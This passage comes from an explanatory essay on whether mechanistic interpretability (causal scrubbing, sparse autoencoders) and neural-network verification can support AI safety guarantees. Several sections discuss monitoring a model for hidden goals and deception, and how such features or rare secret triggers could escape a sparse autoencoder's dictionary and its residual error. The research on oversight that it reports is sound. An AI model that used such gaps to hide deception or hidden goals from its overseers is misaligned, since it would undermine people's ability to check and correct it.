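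A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested this account on a language model with two layers. Here 0% is the model's performance when its induction heads receive an unrelated text. The standard account recovered only 35%. Tested separately, its description of what the head copies recovered 90%, its description of the labels 79%, and its description of what the head searches for 51%. The team then revised the account in stages:

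- Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 62%.
- Letting the head match the last three pieces of text, and not just one, raised it to 76%.
- Leaving several first-layer heads untouched raised it to 91%, but the explanation then said less about what those heads do.
- Describing some of those heads as if they always looked at the current piece gave 86%, with a more specific explanation.

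The team asked some of the researchers who had first described induction heads to guess the result for the standard account, and their guesses were roughly right. They apparently knew that the account was a simplification, but nobody had measured how much it left out.

Redwood Research acknowledged that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it can give a good score to an explanation that leaves out something important. For example, some networks contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. If the test data includes only cases where the rule works, those parts only worsen the network's performance, and scrubbing them away makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

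The method did not catch on widely. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later commented that it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. The results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had been fairly successful on small networks. The account of modular addition held up well when that commenter tested it.

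### How a circuit can pass and still mislead

An ablation test, which removes part of a network and measures the change in output, can understate how much the network uses that part, because other parts may make up for the loss. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 1. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one adds 3 instead. The total falls from 4 to 3, so the first head appears to contribute 1 point when it was contributing 3. A proposed circuit that leaves out the first head could therefore pass an ablation test while misdescribing how the intact network gets its answer.

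This is known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found it across the whole range of text used in training, even when only a single head was removed. The repair is noisy and incomplete. About 30% of it may occur because language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so when one contribution disappears, the others can become larger. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the output of earlier components and have less to cancel when one of those components is removed. These neurons vary from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can't list them once and correct for them.

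A more basic problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. An interpretability researcher would want to know which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

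Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual ways of finding out how a network computes its output. First, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each one as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They counted a match only if intervening on a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

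The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one valid reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a test on it can rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer tasks might reduce the number further in large models, where nobody can count the explanations. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs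 to show why.

The paper also discusses whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions, and few people worry about this. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so.

Several explanations can fit the same network, and whether this weakens a guarantee depends on what the guarantee claims. If one explanation provably gives the right outputs over the whole stated range, it doesn't matter that others do too. But researchers usually check explanations on a sample of inputs, and two that agree on the sample may disagree elsewhere. A claim about the network's internal workings, such as that it contains no mechanism for deception, is even harder to support, because one explanation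 might include such a mechanism and another might not.

### Current standards for faithfulness

Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply that the field learned to reject bad explanations through these tests. Interpretability researchers devised almost all of them, usually to improve methods they wanted to keep. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Redwood's team raised the score of their explanation of induction heads from 35% to 86% by using each low score to decide where to look next. They thought they would have struggled to reach such a precise account with the older, improvised checks.

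This is a good defence of interpretability as a science, but it gives less support to the hope of a safety guarantee, because the tests can disprove an explanation but not prove it.

Standards have become stricter, but not uniform. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most studies still used evaluations of their own devising, which made progress hard to measure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also from 2024, proposed statistical tests of three things:

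- whether the circuit alone preserves the model's behaviour
- whether the behaviour really depends on the circuit and not on the rest of the model
- whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied these tests to six published circuits. One, which completes code documentation, passed the test for unnecessary parts. The paper found that removing a fifth of the connections from two others made little difference, so those circuits had included many unnecessary ones.

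In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated network. Méloux and colleagues think similar ideas could rule out many of the rival explanations they found, because a full causal abstraction must account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. They also favour checking each explanation against several criteria together.

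Scores on all of these criteria are normally averages over a set of inputs, so even a high score can hide errors on individual inputs. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one input and 0.5 on another, and a scrubbed version has 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The averages match, although the explanation is wrong about both inputs. Checking each input separately reveals such errors, but only for inputs in the set. Unless someone turns the circuit into a proof, the claim that it is faithful on new inputs depends on the same assumption ordinary testing makes, which is that new inputs resemble those already tried.

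## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Every circuit test starts from a list of the network's parts. Single neurons are a poor choice of parts because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A researcher who shows that such a neuron drives an answer still can't tell whether the network was using its response to cats or to cars.

Some of this may be accidental. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights. (A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models.) They distinguish this from superposition, which is a property of a whole layer. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations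 and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, credit the hypothesis to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 and write it as

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ.

Here *x* is the list of a layer's *n* activations, *f*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features *m* is much larger than *n*, and on any one input nearly all the *a*ⱼ are zero.

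### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons can represent five features, with some interference. Each pair of activations is a point on a plane, and the five features are arrows of length 1 from the centre, spaced 72° apart. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adding the products.

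If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1. The readings for its neighbours B and E should be 0, but they are cos 72° = 0.31. The readings for C and D are cos 144° = −0.81. The later layer can correct this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only A. The correction breaks down when certain features occur together:

| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
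|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With A and C present, the highest reading is for B, which is absent, and after the subtraction B is the only one left.

The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active on half of inputs. Features of language are often rare, since most sentences have nothing to do with baseball or contract law, for example.

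The example also shows why single neurons are hard to read. All five features affect the first neuron, whose activation is the point's horizontal coordinate, which is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Real layers have far more dimensions than this one. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically interfere by about 1/√*n*, which is about 0.02 in a layer with 2,304 activations.

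### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions, it might be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to do this. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

which has the same form as an ordinary layer, with ReLU as the function that replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from *z*:

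*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

Each column of *W*_d is a direction, and researchers treat it as an estimate of one of the network's features. The columns together make up the dictionary, and an entry is active when its number in *z* is above zero. Gradient descent sets all the weights and constants so as to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of *z* to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could rebuild the activations perfectly out of meaningless directions. Later designs achieve sparsity in other ways, for instance TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest values in *z*.

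Even with a perfect dictionary, the description with the lowest loss can be wrong. In the two-neuron layer, the arrows for A and C add up to 0.62 times the arrow for B. When A and C are both active, an autoencoder with the correct five directions could describe the result correctly as A plus C, for a penalty of 2*λ*, or incorrectly as a weak B, for a penalty of 0.62*λ*. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, so the incorrect one has the lower loss. Researchers hoped that such cases would be rare enough for the lowest-loss dictionary to match the network's own features.

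Real dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on a layer of 2,304 activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They aimed for between 80 and 320 active entries at each token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody could label so many entries by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the passages where an entry is most active and ask it to describe the entry. A model then uses the description to predict where else the entry is active. The entry's interpretability score is the success rate of these predictions.

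### From small models to GPT-4

The method attracted wide attention in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied it to a one-layer transformer. This and similar early work on small models found entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, both leading commercial models at the time. Google DeepMind released a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models the same year. An update from its mechanistic interpretability team from this period lists scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals.

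Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later explained that the team had seen SAEs as a possible route to "an interpretable representation of any activation". That would have been a large step towards a guarantee, because a complete dictionary would list everything a layer was representing, including things nobody had thought of, and someone could then check that deception was not on the list. A probe, the usual alternative, is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, so its user has to know what to look for.

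### Whether the entries are the network's features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and, for each example, added up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these examples, giving each the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity.

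When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. One of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK design recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore did not indicate which dictionary best matched the true features.

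SAEs might work better on real activations than on artificial ones, so other tests used language models. Heap and colleagues adapted a test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, SAEs trained on the real models and on the random copies had similar interpretability scores. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

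This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the dictionaries did differ in ways the standard scores don't measure. Entries for random networks tended to respond to one particular token or a handful, while entries from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues speculate that text is already sparse, because any given word is rare, and that even a random network preserves this sparsity.

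Korznikov and colleagues went a step further and kept part of the autoencoder itself random. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in the loosest they let each direction move only within about 37° of where it started. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted versions came close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures:

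| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The loosest restriction leaves more freedom than the word "random" implies. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction kept within 37° of its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, so training could have put real information into it. Even so, if a heavily restricted dictionary scores nearly as well as an unrestricted one on some measure, a good score on that measure doesn't establish that either has found the network's features.

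Even a well-trained dictionary depends on the size its designer chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and finds that some entries in a larger one resemble entries in a smaller one, while others represent something the smaller one lacked. The paper also trains a second SAE on the directions in the first, and finds that entries which looked like single concepts split into simpler parts that people can also interpret. An entry for Marie Curie, for instance, might split into parts for physics, Poland and famous women. The paper suggests that larger dictionaries are unlikely to converge on one correct set of units, though it leaves open whether such a set exists. It calls the choice of size "subjective" and recommends trying several. A safety claim such as "no entry for deception was active" could therefore be true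 of one dictionary and false of another trained on the same layer.

### Harmful intent and other practical tests

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were a step toward something important, they should already do some practical task at least about as well as simpler methods. In 2025 they reported on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

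Smith and colleagues chose a test that they expected to favour SAEs. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few dictionary entries is less able to do this, so they expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-weight Gemma model. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a forbidden request, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but only asked the model to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests.

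They measured each detector by the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single dictionary entry could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 entries did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

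Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAEs may have missed some of those concepts or captured them imprecisely. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should perform best in this comparison. The failure is therefore better evidence about the usefulness of SAEs than about the superposition hypothesis.

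*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. The study simulated a practitioner who, for each task, picks the classifier that does best on validation data, first from five standard kinds and then with SAE probes added to the options. In ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance dropped slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions in which they thought SAEs might help: very little training data, a rare target, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs brought no overall advantage in any of them.

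One entry shows how the last condition caused problems. It scored 0.99 at recognising the English phrase "living room", but 0.64 on prompts translated into French, because it hardly responded to the French equivalent. An automatic label like "mentions of living rooms" does not show this difference between languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Using only the last token of each prompt, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%. Once the baselines also had a sensible way to use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team being "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until a stronger baseline made the improvement disappear. Newer SAE designs did slightly better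 than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers hoped to use dictionaries to control models as well as to detect concepts. In a technique called steering, they raise an entry's value while the model runs, which should make the model write about that entry's concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The ratings were combined so that failing at any one dragged down the whole score.

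| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE entry with an automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

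Counting words was much better at detection than the automatically labelled entries. Poor labels seem to have caused much of this gap, because choosing the entry with labelled examples removed most of it (last row). Choosing entries this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched entries to the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters. Steering with these entries came close to the LoRA result but fell short of prompting. They add, fairly, that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. One of their filters kept only entries that seemed likely to be good for steering, so the result shows that some entries work well for this purpose. A developer who needs to control a particular behaviour may not find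 such an entry for it.

Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team would deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment", and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Besides their harmful intent results, they cited negative results on probing and steering from Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, and further negative results on making models forget dangerous knowledge. They added that SAEs were not useless and would stay in the team's toolkit. In its later essay, the team calls its earlier focus on reconstruction and sparsity scores a tactical error, and says it learned far more from practical tasks.

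### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs were most useful for finding something unexpected, which probes can't do. Early in the harmful-intent project, one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. Without this discovery, the team could have trained a detector of question marks and believed that it detected harm. They cleaned up the data before running the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score was partly due to an SAE.

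Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success with a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE entry repeatedly flagged sentences that the dataset labelled grammatical, many of which were actually ungrammatical. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the vote differed from a quarter of the labels. They later found that an ordinary classifier could have revealed the same labelling errors. The advantage of SAEs here may be mostly convenience, because public collections of labelled entries already exist.

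Other discoveries concern the models themselves. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with showing that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and credits a close relative of the SAE with showing that models plan ahead. In the example most relevant to safety, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it, and SAEs were useful in the search. Google DeepMind praises the exercise but points out that the investigators also had the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task was a clever text search. It is unclear whether the same methods would find a goal that had arisen by accident.

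A researcher can find a model's hidden goal from one revealing feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but to show that the model has no hidden goal, they would have to account for everything the dictionary leaves out.

### The part left over

The difference between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction, *e* = *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to describe. When Jørgensen and Hansen steer a model, they change one entry, decode the result, and add *e* back before the model continues. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the later layers still receive an unexplained component on every token.

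Smith and colleagues measured how much detecting harmful intent depended on the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE reconstructions. The probe on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs they had trained further on chat data. The reconstructions had lost some information relevant to safety, and tests on familiar prompts alone would barely have shown it.

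Average error is a poor guide to this danger because rare events barely affect it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, perhaps because it responds to a secret trigger phrase. Suppose also that it is very prominent when active, with a squared size equal to the total variance of the layer's activations. A dictionary that omitted it could still explain 99.9999% of the variance. Adding an entry for such a feature would barely reduce the training error, so gradient descent may not learn one. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the features that most designs missed were the rare ones. Size is also a poor measure of influence, since a small component can change the output if later layers give it large weights.

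In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, Robert Wiblin raised the same worry. He suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. No one has published a threshold for how small the remainder would have to be, and Google DeepMind's essay leaves open what level of error would be good enough. The essay also reports that the error "shows no signs of going away", and that larger dictionaries capture new concepts that had previously been part of it. So at least some of the remainder is meaningful content, and a larger dictionary captures only part of it.

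The 2026 studies improved the labels and the tests without reducing the reconstruction error. Jørgensen and Hansen used Google DeepMind's existing SAEs, so their better labels did not change the error. In the artificial data, TopK found several times as many true features as the other designs while explaining the same 71% of the variance, so a design can find more true features without reducing the error. For a guarantee, a developer would need a limit on the error's effect on the model's output for every input in the stated range. Even a very small average error over sampled text does not provide that limit.

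## What it costs to prove a bound from an explanation

Circuit tests measure how well an explanation holds on sampled inputs, but a proof has to cover every input and account for whatever the unexplained parts of the network do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measured how much computation such proofs take for a very small transformer. The Alignment Research Center funded the project.

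### Picking the largest of four numbers

The transformer reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and these got 99.92% of lists right on average.

In their explanation, the head first gives more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying a number's weight by about 3.4. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. In the list 10, 40, 41, 12, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 41. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists have no number above 6. The rest of the network, including a direct path from the last number to the output, has little effect.

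Each proof shows that the model answers at least a certain share of all lists correctly. It combines a theorem with a computation. The theorem is that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this design, never outputs more than that model's true accuracy. Running the program on one model's weights then gives a bound for that model, and anyone who doubts the bound can rerun the program. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

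The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the list would multiply the number of lists by 64, and four was the longest length the team could feasibly check this way.

Knowing how the model works allows a much shorter proof. Attention takes a weighted average, so the 10 and the 40 in the example can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than two 10s or two 40s would, whichever is worse. The program therefore only has to check lists made from three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order, which lowers the bound only slightly because order mostly doesn't affect the output. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is below the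 true accuracy because whenever the model fails on one of these simpler lists, the proof can't count any list that depends on it as correct.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They bound different parts of the calculation separately, which can waste a lot of information. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts, and both depend on the largest number in the list. If that number is small, the parts are 5 and −1, and if it is large, they are 1 and 3. The lead is 4 in both cases, but adding the worst value of each part gives 1 − 1 = 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which recovers the full lead of 4 in this example. On the trained models, the correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy at about the same cost:

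| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with the direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a standard bound on the error from simplifying | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

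The last proof guarantees correct answers on only about 57 lists. The one above it guarantees far more because it bounds the differences between output scores, and only those differences affect which answer the model gives.

### Errors that add up in the worst case

A 64-by-64 table, computed from the weights, determines how much attention each number gets. In the trained models, one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the table with that pattern still gave a guarantee of 67.5%.

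This table is the product of four smaller tables, and simplifying each one separately would have shortened the proof. But the bound on the total error then had to cover the worst possible combination of the four small errors. This made it orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

This gets worse with size because the worst-case error grows faster than the typical error. If a hundred unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10, but it could be 100. Depth can widen the gap further. If each of ten layers usually leaves an error about the same size but could triple it, a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for an error 59,049 times the original.

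To prove a better bound, a researcher needs to explain why the errors don't all add up in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable explanation exists, because the errors have no structure. They suggest that later work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. A proof based on a sparse autoencoder would face the same problem with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

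The experiment did show that a better explanation makes a better proof possible. Among proofs of the same kind, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models whose attention came closer to the single pattern. Shorter proofs also left less of the model's behaviour unexplained. Running every list leaves about a billion output scores unexplained, while the proof with three numbers leaves about 16,000 quantities unexplained and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to score an explanation, and unlike a causal scrubbing score, it doesn't depend on which inputs a researcher sampled.

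These proofs have little advantage over testing for establishing average accuracy, though. Testing one of these models on a random sample of 10,000 lists would normally estimate its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, much more tightly than any of the shortened proofs. A proof is more valuable when a rare failure matters or when nobody knows which inputs the system will receive.

Gross and colleagues also tested the approach on 604 more models, trained on lists of various lengths. All were one-layer transformers with no blocks of ordinary neurons and no rescaling of activations, both of which are standard in language models. The team couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and acknowledged that the proofs had not led to any qualitatively new insights about the models.

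### Verifying a network without explaining it

Formal verification of neural networks is a separate, larger field that tries to prove properties of a network without first working out what algorithm it has learned. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs, then tries to prove the claim or find an input that violates it.

Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. With a fixed set of neurons outputting positive values and the rest outputting zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the question is easy to answer. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and zero outputs, or about 10⁹⁰.

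Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here a solution is an input that violates the claim, and running the network on that input checks it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

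The proof turns a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause on a list true by choosing which variables are true. A typical clause is "*A* or *B* or not *C*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can calculate

ReLU(1 − *A* − *B* − (1 − *C*)),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. A network with one such neuron for each clause can add up the results and so count the false clauses. Its inputs could also be fractions, but *A* − ReLU(2*A* − 1) is zero when *A* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between, so a second output can flag fractions. Proving that the first output never reaches 0 while the second is 0 is the same as proving that no choice makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

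Modern verifiers usually avoid checking most of the combinations. They calculate limits on each neuron's value over the whole range of inputs, which often shows that a neuron is always on or always off. If the limits on the output are too loose to settle the claim, the verifier splits the problem in two and tries again on each half. For example, it may assume that an uncertain neuron is on in one half and off in the other.

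An annual competition tracks how far this can go. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. The best results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Weights | Claim | Settled |
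|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets a stated rule over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 200 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

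When Katz and colleagues first worked on the collision-avoidance networks, some of the proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. The competition includes image classifiers trained this way. The one for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can certify 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for these networks, verifiers left up to 14% of the claims unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

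Verifiers can also have bugs. When tools disagree, the competition requires the one that reports a violation to produce a working counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. The perfect result on vision transformers came from ACT, while the next best tool settled only 123 of the 200 problems. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other networks. The vision benchmark also excludes most of the images with counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to catching a false proof. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation.

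The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track, although its developers built it in two months using an AI coding tool. If AI systems can write good verifiers this quickly, the software may become much cheaper, but users will have even more reason to want an independent check. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. They also point out that many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while real computers round, so very close cases can come out differently when the network runs.

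### From pixels to deception

The claim that no small change to an image alters its label is easy to state exactly. Let *x* be the image, *xᵢ* the brightness of pixel *i*, and *ε* the largest change allowed. The claim is:

for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel, the network scores "fish" above every other label.

Every term is a number that the network receives or calculates. Whether the original label was right doesn't come into it.

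A faster verifier would not help prove that "the model does not deceive its users" until someone had stated the claim in this form. They would have to define which conversations count, what the user believes before and after, whether the model represents its statement as false, and when a false statement is acceptable, as in fiction. The user's beliefs are not in the network. Researchers would need interpretability to tell whether the model represents a statement as false, and the experiments with sparse autoencoders give little reason to think they can do so reliably.

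One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, shows what a verifier can do with language today. Part of it covers people asking a chatbot whether it is human, which the chatbot should answer truthfully. The benchmark's creators generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the results. The verifier must prove or refute the claim that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons recognises every point in the box as this kind of question. The two best tools settled all 1,080 such claims, including some about medical questions, proving 418 and refuting 662.

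This statement is exact and important, but it covers only the small classifier. It doesn't prove that the language model will place a new rewording inside the box, or that the chatbot will tell the truth once the classifier has recognised the question. A refutation may not matter in practice either, because the counterexample might not correspond to any sentence.

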